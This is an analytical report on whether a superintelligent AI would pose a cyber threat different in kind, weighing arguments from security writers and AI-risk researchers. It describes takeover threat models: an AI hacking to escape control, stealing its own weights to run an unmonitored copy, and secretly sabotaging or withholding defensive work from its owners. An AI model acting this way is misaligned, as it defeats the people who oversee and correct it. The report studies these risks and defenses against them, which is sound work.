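# Whether a Superintelligent System Would Be a Different Kind of Cyber Threat

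## The claim and the attackers it compares

A superintelligent system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, including hacking. No such system exists. Some writers hold that one could break into almost any computer system, and that this would differ in kind from what skilled people or today's AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can do. Critics ask how it would get in. Some argue that volume and persistence explain most of the damage attackers do, and others argue that strong AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Since nobody can test a superintelligent attacker, both sides rely on arguments, mathematical models and extrapolation from weaker attackers.

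### An ordinary intrusion

All software contains mistakes, which programmers call bugs. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) that a modern application has hundreds if not thousands of them, most of them obscure and inconsequential. But some are vulnerabilities, a term for any flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Developing an exploit for a known vulnerability can take a lot of work.

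Schneier's example is the intrusion at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 attackers, whom he identifies as the Chinese military, exploited a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a software package for building web applications, to get into a portal where consumers filed complaints. From there they moved to other parts of the network, where they found usernames and passwords that gave them access to still more of it. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people. In this account, the attackers used an exploit to get in and ordinary login details to go further. An intrusion takes several steps, and an attacker who is brilliant at one still has to complete the others.

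A defender can break the chain in several places. A patch removes a vulnerability, but only on systems where someone has installed it. Detection, or noticing an intruder at work, can end an intrusion well after the first break-in, and at Equifax the downloading went on for months.

The hardest vulnerability to defend against is the zero-day, which has no patch because the system's maker does not yet know about it. Zero-days are valuable, but owning one is weak evidence of skill. According to an article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "hacking"*, most countries that want powerful exploits buy them because they lack the talent or infrastructure to develop them, and criminals have also used zero-days to make money.

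How much an attacker gains from skill depends on the target. According to Digital Today, Schneier sorts vulnerabilities by how hard they are to find and how hard they are to patch. In cloud web applications built on standard software, vulnerabilities may be hard to find, but the operator can patch them quickly once they are found. In networked home appliances and industrial equipment, they are often easy to find and hard or impossible to patch. So against an old, unpatched industrial controller, a superintelligent attacker would have little advantage over an unskilled one with a list of known vulnerabilities. If it has an advantage, it should be against targets whose vulnerabilities are hard to find.

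All of this affects the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it.

### Three attackers on four dimensions

The claim compares a superintelligent system with two weaker attackers. The first is an aggressive attacker, human or automated, that makes many rapid, unrestrained attempts but has no unusual skill. The second is a moderately capable system, an AI that attacks about as well as a competent human professional.

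In *Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay on Schneier on Security about AI and work in general, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders name four dimensions on which an AI can have an advantage over people. These dimensions are also convenient for comparing attackers. Speed is doing a task that people also do well, but faster, such as sharpening blurry images. Scale is doing in millions of places at once what a person does in one, as advertising systems do when they choose an ad for each internet user. Scope is doing more kinds of things than any one person could, even if a specialist does each of them better. Sophistication is taking more factors into account than a person can, as do chess programs and AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts protein shapes.

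The three attackers fall on these dimensions roughly as follows.

| Attacker | Speed | Scale | Scope | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive attacker | High | Many targets at once | A few familiar methods | Low |
| Moderately capable system | High | Many copies at once | The methods of a competent professional | A competent professional's |
| Superintelligent system | High, perhaps far higher | Many copies at once | Nearly every field | Beyond the best human experts |

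The three attackers need not differ much in speed or scale, since anyone can automate an attack and the owner of an AI can run copies of it. The claim therefore depends mainly on sophistication and partly on scope. A fair test would give the moderately capable system as many copies and as much running time as the superintelligent one. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the stronger system won through intelligence or numbers. Schneier and Sanders also point out that a given amount of computing power generally requires a trade-off between scale and sophistication, so the most sophisticated attacker may also run in the fewest copies.

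AI systems have already moved a long way along all four dimensions. In October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that AI agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers in sophistication, though the most skilled people would probably keep an edge "for now". AI systems have since become stronger, and in late 2026 the best can carry out whole intrusions without a person directing each step. None is superintelligent, and no one knows when one might be. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

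### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the reading group notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014) summarize them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is best at tasks they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom explains this last form by comparing humans with other animals.

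Speed and collective superintelligence are closer to scaled-up versions of human attackers. A hundred thousand competent hackers, or one who works a hundred thousand times faster, would still mostly try what competent hackers try. But speed and numbers are not interchangeable. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The same can be true of an intrusion. Suppose a defender takes an hour to patch a new vulnerability and a competent attacker needs a day to write the exploit. If the work can't be divided, a thousand such attackers would all be too late, but one who works fifty times faster would finish about half an hour before the patch.

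Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with merely human skills could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated against it. He starts from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI with human-level abilities. By those estimates, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. His argument makes AI look more dangerous but superintelligence less central to the danger, because a very large number of moderately capable systems could cause the catastrophe.

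Only quality superintelligence is plainly different in kind. One objection is that a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work through every step of any computation a machine performs, so quality would be nothing more than extreme speed. This is correct in principle but has little force in practice, because no attacker would last long enough to finish the steps. We therefore have to judge a difference of kind against the time and money a real attacker could have.

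Bostrom thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others. They differ in direct reach, his term for the tasks each form is especially good at. A vast team of moderately capable systems might attack in familiar ways one year and build a quality superintelligence the next.

### Hacking as a "superpower"

Bostrom lists hacking among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. The other five are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

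This is a much stronger condition than being better than the best human expert. The rest of civilization includes every security team, every software company that writes patches and every other AI that defenders can use. A system could be better than any individual hacker and still lose to all of them combined. Arguments about superintelligent hacking are misleading when the writer establishes only the weaker condition but draws conclusions that need the stronger one.

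How far such a system might surpass people is guesswork. Miles Brundage, in his *superintelligence review*, notes that Bostrom follows the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in thinking that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than that between Einstein and a superintelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous physical power. Davis answers that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant, rather than a human, is to a mouse. His point is fair for hacking, because more intelligence helps only to the extent that the target has weaknesses to find.

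### Four senses of "qualitatively greater"

People use the phrase "difference in kind" loosely. Schneier applied it in 2021 to AI hacking of social, economic and political systems because of its speed, scale and scope, and said he was not assuming any runaway growth in machine intelligence. He and Sanders later wrote that changes in degree may turn into changes in kind, as in high-frequency trading, where computers trade faster than people and also use different strategies. This usage is reasonable, but it would make many existing technologies different in kind, so the claim about superintelligence needs a stricter definition. Here, a difference in kind is a gap in results that the weaker attacker could not close with more attempts, time or copies, and any smaller gap is a difference of degree. Under that definition, "qualitatively greater" can mean four things, each with its own test.

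A superintelligent attacker may reach targets that weaker attackers can't reach in any number of attempts. This is a demanding claim, because a weaker attacker with any appreciable chance per attempt will eventually get in if its attempts are independent, which makes the gap one of degree. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 500. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may fail each time for the same reason and a defender may notice the early attempts. The test is therefore to give the weaker attacker increasing budgets against the same target and see whether its success rate keeps rising or levels off.

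The attacker may use kinds of attack that nobody else knows. Such an attack would use a method that experts could not place in any existing category, even after examining it. A zero-day does not qualify by itself, because it may be a new example of a familiar type of mistake. The advantage can wear off once defenders have recorded and described the attack, because weaker attackers can then learn it too.

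Defenses that work against other attackers may stop working against a superintelligent system. Testing this requires a moderately capable system and a stronger one to attack the same network, with and without a given defense. If detection software stops most intrusions by the moderately capable system but hardly any by the stronger one, the claim holds for that defense. Another defense, such as disconnecting the machine from the network altogether, might still stop the stronger system.

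Lastly, the worst outcome may be far more severe than that of an ordinary intrusion. Ordinary intruders have stolen records on 147 million people, but lasting control of a country's infrastructure would be a much greater harm. This sense of "different kind" is the hardest to test, since nobody can run the experiment. It also depends on what the attacker wants and how much damage the target makes possible, neither of which measures the attacker's skill.

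An attacker can meet one of these conditions and fail the rest. For example, someone might discover a new kind of attack that works on a single model of office printer. Nobody else knows the method, so the attacker meets the novelty condition. But the printer still has its factory password, and an aggressive attacker without the new method would have got in by guessing it. The office's monitoring software raises the alarm as usual when the printer starts to contact other machines. At worst, the attacker reads some documents in the print queue.

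## Must the mechanism be named?

People who expect a superintelligent system to break into almost any computer rarely explain how it would. They say they can't, because anyone who could describe a far better hacker's methods would already be about as good. Critics answer that without a description of the attack, nobody can check whether it would work or prepare for it.

The critics are asking for a reason to believe the claim. They also want guidance, because a person who fully accepts the claim still has to decide what to protect and how.

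### The demand for guidance

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that systems well short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe if states build autonomous agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies and then lose control of them. They complain mainly about the lack of guidance from researchers who also worry about dangerous AI but, in their view, show only that a disaster is conceivable.

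In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues catalogued ways AI could do harm. Dubber and Lazar say the catalogue's account of a real loss of control amounts to a general conjecture that a superintelligent system would deceive people. Yoshua Bengio and others warned in 2025 that such a system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Dubber and Lazar object that this work leaves out the "operational mechanism" by which the system would turn those goals into large-scale damage. Both works mention hacking as a possible route to harm, but the danger they describe comes from the nature of a misaligned superintelligence and hardly at all from how computer networks work.

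A forecast that strings together many uncertain steps, without evidence for how one leads to the next, gives a government little reason to act now instead of waiting for clearer signs. Dubber and Lazar try to do better for military agents. They go stage by stage through an attack that uses mostly existing tools, and they recommend that states keep such agents away from rogue actors, learn how to disable one that has escaped, and maintain manual backups for critical infrastructure.

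The manual backups suggest that the complaint goes slightly too far. If the staff of a waterworks can open a valve by hand, they can do it however the attacker got into the control system. Defenses like this require only a description of the harm. But the waterworks needs some idea of how an attacker would get in to choose sensibly between faster patching, training staff to recognize fraud, and replacing its hardware.

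### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the concept of superintelligence itself. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that comparisons of intelligence between species are poorly defined and that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. They prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

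Narayanan and Kapoor split the feared catastrophe into two steps. Growing capabilities give an AI power, and enough power lets it escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that dangerous power has to follow. Organizations can restrict a capable system, for example by monitoring it and applying the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

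For an intruder, capability is the skill to find a flaw and write an exploit, and power is control of the machines and accounts behind it. Capability doesn't always bring power; at Equifax, the exploit alone gave the attackers access only to a complaints portal. But the distinction is least reassuring for hacking. Kapoor argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world. That is true of an AI that needs an employer's permission to run the payroll, but a thief with the payroll manager's password doesn't need that permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out the state-built attackers that worry Dubber and Lazar.

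The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast, defends the concept of superintelligence in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a parody, a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues on the impossibility of "super-sized machines". Like intelligence, size is not well defined. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The group thinks intelligence, too, is confusing to compare in close cases but easy in extreme ones. The parody is a good answer to the charge of vagueness. If one system found serious flaws in every program it examined and the best human teams found none, nobody would need a definition of intelligence to say which was the better hacker.

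The AI Futures Project also disputes that human performance is near any ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The group replies that people writing in 1980 would have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom later forecasters surpassed with statistical methods and better ways of combining predictions. It compares setting the ceiling at the current human record to seeing someone run at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

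The group borrows a joke about security from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but the Mossad will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. The group argues that ordinary security depends on knowing who your friends are, on your enemies spending less than a state would, and on the law outlasting them. A hostile superintelligence would break these assumptions. But the analogy is weaker evidence about skill than it looks, because the Mossad in the joke bypasses the encryption with drones, agents and money, which are power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The comparison shows what an attacker with a state's resources can do, but not how a superintelligent system would get those resources.

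Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the response mostly failed to address their argument. They had never claimed that human biology marks a limit. They compare an AI with people who themselves use AI, so better AI makes both more capable. They add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This resembles Bostrom's condition for a superpower, which is an ability beyond everyone else's combined. The two sides still disagree. A later reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right and that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

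In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think machines far outclass people in chess because it rewards fast sequential calculation, and that few real-world tasks are like this. They do not say whether hacking is one of them, and it seems to be only partly like chess. Searching a program for flaws is fairly similar if the attacker has a copy of the program, because the attacker can test millions of possibilities in private and see at once which ones work. Guessing how an unseen company has arranged its network, or which employee will open an attachment, is more like forecasting. Their argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that a machine would have a vast advantage in this kind of guessing, but much less reason to doubt that it would have one in the search for flaws.

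### The chess argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the demand for a mechanism in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, by arguing that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He believes that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than some ordinary grandmaster, but he is too weak a player to tell their moves apart in advance and would guess the same move for either. His belief is still testable because he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

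He and Nate Soares update the opponent to the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that nobody weaker than Stockfish can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. They extend this to the real world, writing that the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to foresee and the easier it is to foresee that it will reach its goal.

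This reasoning is sound but limited. People can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, so a critic who insists on the steps is asking for more than good predictions usually require. Chess provides an example of a difference in kind as this report defines it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines all the world's grandmasters jointly choosing one move a day against AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. The writer would bet a life's savings on the program. Nobody has run the experiment, but if the guess is right, neither extra players nor extra time would close the gap.

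Yudkowsky says that such a prediction requires knowing what the driver wants and trusting the driver to plan well and to know the city. The last condition is doubtful for an intruder, who starts without a map of the network and may set off an alarm while making one. The airport example also assumes that a route exists, since even the best driver will miss the flight if every bridge on the way is closed.

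The same point applies to games. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligent player would do no better against a careful child than an ordinary adult would. A better player can be expected to win only in games where extra skill can change the result. Skill makes a great deal of difference in chess, but chess is an unusual model for an attack on a computer in three respects.

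Chess players start with equal forces, and we can use Elo ratings, which are based on players' results, to estimate how much that matters. If a player is rated *d* points below the opponent, the expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 0.003 against a program rated 3500. By a common rough estimate, a pawn is worth 200 points and a queen is worth about nine pawns. Without its queen, the program would play like someone rated 1700, and its expected score against the grandmaster would fall to about 0.01. The conversion is crude, partly because developers can train a program to play at a disadvantage. Still, a large enough handicap outweighs any amount of skill. In computer security, the starting positions are rarely equal. The defender owns the machines, can read all the logs and can disconnect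 everything, while the attacker can choose among thousands of defenders and needs only one of them to have been careless.

The rules of chess are also fixed, and both players obey them. An intruder is bound only by the rules the machine enforces, which may differ from those its designers intended. This favors the attacker and is a good reason to take unnamed methods seriously. But a defender can change the system, by replacing a program during an attack or by moving a process back to paper.

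Finally, defenders can repair a computer system, whereas a chess player can't change the board. A losing side in chess can sometimes reach a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break however long it tries, and chess programs are known to misjudge some drawn positions of this sort. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes one case in which a program recommended a line as winning and only recognized it as a draw when the players went through the moves one by one. The post's conclusion that a program can crush people without being perfect is fair. But fortresses are rare accidents in chess, while in computing people build the equivalent on purpose. Patches close individual flaws for good, and formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, may exclude whole classes of flaws, though how much it can exclude is a separate question.

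Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mechanism in their book through a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), runs an unmonitored copy of itself and gains access to biological laboratories. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and treats every obstacle that Sable gets past as an opportunity for defense. Sable might have failed if the company had guarded the weights more tightly, or if the laboratories had done the same with their equipment. Someone who accepts the chess argument would say that a real Sable would choose another route. It might, but each route that defenders close leaves it fewer options, and an attacker forced to use its fourth-best plan will succeed less often unless good plans are unlimited.

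### Buterin's argument and the replies

The fullest exchange on whether defenders could keep up began in July 2025, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay responding to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, a misaligned system named Consensus-1 wipes out humanity in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with annotations on the forum LessWrong, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and others joined the discussion.

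Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument. He objects that it gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and aging by 2029. His argument about software can be set out in four premises:

1. A superintelligent system can find flaws in software that nobody else would find.
2. A system that can do this can also help people write software without such flaws.
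3. Defenders will have a system of about that strength, and it will work for them.
4. They will use it on the software that matters before an attacker strikes.

If all four are true, no attacker, however clever, can break into the most important systems through their software. This would hold even for methods nobody has thought of, since exploiting a flaw requires the flaw to exist.

Both sides accept the first premise. Buterin concedes that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker will find lots of bugs in the short term.

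He supports the second premise with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. This evidence is thin, and a trend toward fewer bugs doesn't show that they will disappear. *AI 2027* describes a hundred million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. Buterin's better argument is that if all of these together couldn't produce code free of serious flaws, we should doubt that superintelligence is anywhere near as powerful as the scenario claims. He expects some bugs to survive in programs whose purpose is hard to specify and in consumer software where nobody pays for perfection, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He returned to verified code in a 2026 essay.

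The dilemma works against anyone who thinks a superintelligent system can do everything except write secure software. But it establishes only that such software is possible. Somebody still has to own the system that writes it, and the critics focused on this.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made two objections. He first restated the chess argument. A misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any we can come up with, so showing that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion each have drawbacks proves little. This works against a list of methods, but less well against Buterin's point about software, which does not depend on guessing the method. Buterin's point still leaves other ways in, however, such as deceiving the staff. Demski's second objection was to the third premise. In the scenario, AIs would produce all the defensive technology, and the best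 AIs are allied with each other. They could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Having more companies would not necessarily help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubted that an AI could hold back useful work without giving itself away. Its owners could ask it for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for fifty of their own, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great one. Kokotajlo thought the AI would get away with it. He said OpenAI could be investing in better ways to limit its own power and isn't, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from a few nonprofits would achieve little, but pressure from the government and most of civil society would achieve a lot, and that a company's whole staff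 is closer to the second case. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if everyone at the company wanted the defenses and distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it.

So the third premise depends on facts about people: whether more than one company is near the front of AI development, whether any of their systems is trustworthy, and whether anyone in charge is worried.

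The fourth premise is about time. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular strategy quickly enough. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, and he fears that an AI six months behind would lose anyway, because the stronger one might sabotage its work or think of something the weaker one hadn't. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but even then he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. A six-month lag seems fine to Davidson because, he argues, both a takeover and the defenses against it require physical construction that takes years.

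They were discussing air filters, disease sensors and other physical countermeasures, and neither applied the figure to software. The figure looks worse for the defender in software, because nothing has to be built. At 2,400 times human speed, six months amount to 1,200 years of thinking for every copy of the system. But a lead in thinking time is useful only while there are flaws left to find. If a power grid's operators had replaced its software with something sound before the lead began, the extra centuries might gain the attacker very little. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that defenders would act so early. He pointed out that chatbots had already drawn some people into delusions, and nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it.

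Kokotajlo comes closest to discussing hacking in a remark about France. He says that even if France's power grid and network could resist a superintelligent hacker, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones made in the United States and China. He may be right about that scenario, but it means his pessimism does not rest on hacking, and someone who shares it could still think that a well-defended network would hold.

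### Which targets, how fast, against which defenses

An argument without a mechanism can still show that refuting every named method does not refute the claim, because the list of methods may be incomplete. It also justifies predicting that if a target has flaws within reach and two attackers have similar resources, the more skillful one should get in more often. That is enough reason to look for evidence and to prefer defenses that don't depend on knowing the method.

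The chess argument can't identify which targets have exploitable flaws. A company's mail server is connected to the internet and runs millions of lines of code, while a dam might have gates that open only when someone turns a wheel. The argument gives the same confidence of victory over both because it depends only on the attacker's skill, so judging the dam to be safer requires reasoning about the mechanism of attack.

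The chess argument also leaves open how long an attack would take. Stockfish's opponent has to move before the clock runs out, but an intruder may have to wait weeks for an administrator to log in. A more intelligent system could shorten that wait only by finding a method that doesn't depend on the login. An attack would count as a win in the chess argument whether it took an hour or two years, although in two years the defender could replace the whole network.

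An argument that names no mechanism also can't rank defenses. Patching, monitoring and offline backups fail for different reasons, and a superintelligent system might easily defeat one and be unable to defeat another. A hospital that keeps a copy of its patient records on disks in a locked cupboard can't judge whether the attacker could reach them unless someone proposes how.

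## The mechanisms proposed

Writers who do say how a superintelligent system would break in have proposed six main mechanisms. The system might discover unknown kinds of flaw, carry out very long plans without a mistake, or hide from defenders by predicting what they watch. It might also combine hacking with persuasion, run many fast copies that share what they learn, or corrupt the software defenders rely on. Most of these proposals come from writing about how an AI could take over the world, where hacking usually gets only a sentence or two. The writers seldom ask whether a large enough number of weaker attackers could do the same.

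### Unknown kinds of flaw

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, expects a superintelligent system to use methods that no one foresees. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and still cover only a small part of what such a system might try. In computer security, the boldest version of this idea is that the system would find new classes of flaw, not just new examples of familiar mistakes.

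Human researchers have found new classes of flaw in computer hardware. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in closely spaced rows. In 2014, researchers showed that a program that rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows can flip bits in a neighboring row, even if that row belongs to another program. This effect is called Rowhammer, and the following year Google researchers used it to take full control of a machine. The attack doesn't need a mistake in the software, because the memory chips don't behave as programmers assume.

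Spectre, an attack that researchers announced in January 2018, exploits the way modern processors save time by guessing. A processor that doesn't yet know which branch of a program to follow picks one, starts work on it, and throws the results away if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small and fast memory, and an attacker can infer secrets by timing later reads. Processors had guessed this way since the 1990s, so the flaw was present in much of the world's computing equipment for about two decades before anyone published it.

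Rowhammer and Spectre show that an attacker can get past software that contains no ordinary bugs. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because human experts discovered them, and at least two groups found Spectre independently at about the same time. Engineers had also long known that memory cells can disturb their neighbors, and cryptographers had known since the 1990s that timing can leak secrets. Spectre belongs to an existing family, side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Neither discovery lets an attacker into every computer. The attacker normally has to get a program running on the target machine first, and a Rowhammer attack can easily crash the machine because the attacker can't fully control which bits flip.

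Greater intelligence could help by connecting fields. Taking over a machine with Rowhammer requires knowing how memory cells leak charge and how an operating system decides which program may use which memory, and few people know both. A system with expert knowledge of everything from chip physics to web browsers could look for thousands of such connections. A large team of specialists would have the same knowledge between them, but someone would have to think to ask the right question.

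Two side-channel specialists predicted that AI would not change their field much, because it could find only variations of known vulnerabilities and not fundamentally different ones. They said this in a podcast episode from 2024 or earlier, which Intel summarizes on its website, so they were judging far weaker systems than those of late 2026. Even if learning from examples limits a system in this way, the limit need not apply to one that runs its own experiments on a chip.

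Another objection is that the superintelligent system would arrive too late, because if a general-purpose model can work out new exploits, thousands of models built for that purpose will have worked them out long before. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a post on LessWrong, discusses this argument and treats it as an open question. Specialized tools may well do better in a field that many people study, but GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, beat specialized models at many language tasks.

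The mechanism also needs software flaws to exploit. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, another forum post, predicts that hacking will be one of the main ways for an AI to gain power, but points out that every vulnerability comes from somebody's coding mistake or broken assumption. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, calls code with no vulnerabilities an impossible goal, but he thinks AI tools could leave programs without any that are easy to find. This would hurt aggressive attackers most. The best searchers would find the few remaining flaws, so the superintelligent system's lead over its rivals could grow even while it could enter fewer systems.

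Security failures caused by broken assumptions may persist even after coding mistakes are eliminated. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software checking, lists four security failures from a single week. It attributes all of them to misplaced trust between components, in code that worked as written. The company says auditors miss such problems because hardly anyone writes the assumptions down.

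A superintelligent system could be a different kind of threat if it discovered a new class of flaw. A million copies of an attacker that never thinks to examine the memory chip will find no flaws there, however long they run. But nobody has shown that competent attackers would never think of it. Two groups found Spectre independently, which suggests that people often discover such flaws once the necessary background knowledge exists. The system's advantage would also shrink once others had studied the attack.

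### What a lower bound shows

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the structures found in living things set only a lower bound on what is possible. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, so machines like that can exist. Evolution works by accidental mutation and has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the whole neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, because rerouting it would take a handful of mutations that are useless separately. Human engineers can make such changes together, and they have already surpassed nature in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much smarter AI to go further.

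In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had also used the phrase "lower bound" to describe a scenario in which an AI kills everyone with microscopic machines. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines that scenario.

This reasoning is about biology and tiny machines. Applied to hacking, it would mean that a greater intelligence would find more flaws than people have. People are limited searchers too, since an expert can keep only so much code in mind and tends to look where earlier experts found something. An exploit that combines six harmless-looking oddities may be as hard for a human hacker to reach as the shorter nerve is for evolution. The game of Go offers some support. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person, without seeing any human games. People had studied Go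 for more than two thousand years, and their best play was still well short of what was possible.

The argument gives good reason to expect undiscovered flaws, but no way to estimate how many there are. Rowhammer and Spectre show that at least two important classes of hardware flaw were still undiscovered in 2013. That history is consistent with three more classes remaining today, or three hundred.

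In biology, we can better estimate the room for improvement because physics gives us an independent measure. The chemical bonds in diamond are at least ten times as strong as the forces that hold a folded protein together, so we know roughly how much room there is. When the physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1959 how small information storage could become, he allowed 100 atoms for each bit and could check that figure against DNA, which uses about 50. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for the flaws left in a computer.

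Statisticians can estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches, and the same method can estimate how many flaws are in a program. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, a second team finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all of them. That makes about 100 in total, including 30 that neither team found. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000. But the method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. If some flaws are too hard for either team to find, the overlap can't show how many there are, and those are the flaws that matter for a superintelligent attacker.

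Flaws also differ from the facts of biology in that defenders remove them. Makers of memory chips and processors changed their designs after Rowhammer and Spectre, although the repairs have been slow and incomplete. The number of known flaws that remain exploitable can therefore fall even as people discover more.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* compares a defender facing unforeseeable methods to a knight facing nuclear weapons, who would gain little by restricting his enemies' access to horses and swords. The post calls this picture of the threat "far from guaranteed". MIRI makes a similar comparison between a modern army and one from the eleventh century. Both comparisons fairly illustrate how hard it is to foresee an invention, but they depend on the new weapon working against its target. An exploit works only if the target has a flaw, whereas a bomb can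 destroy a castle however well it was built.

### Long plans without error

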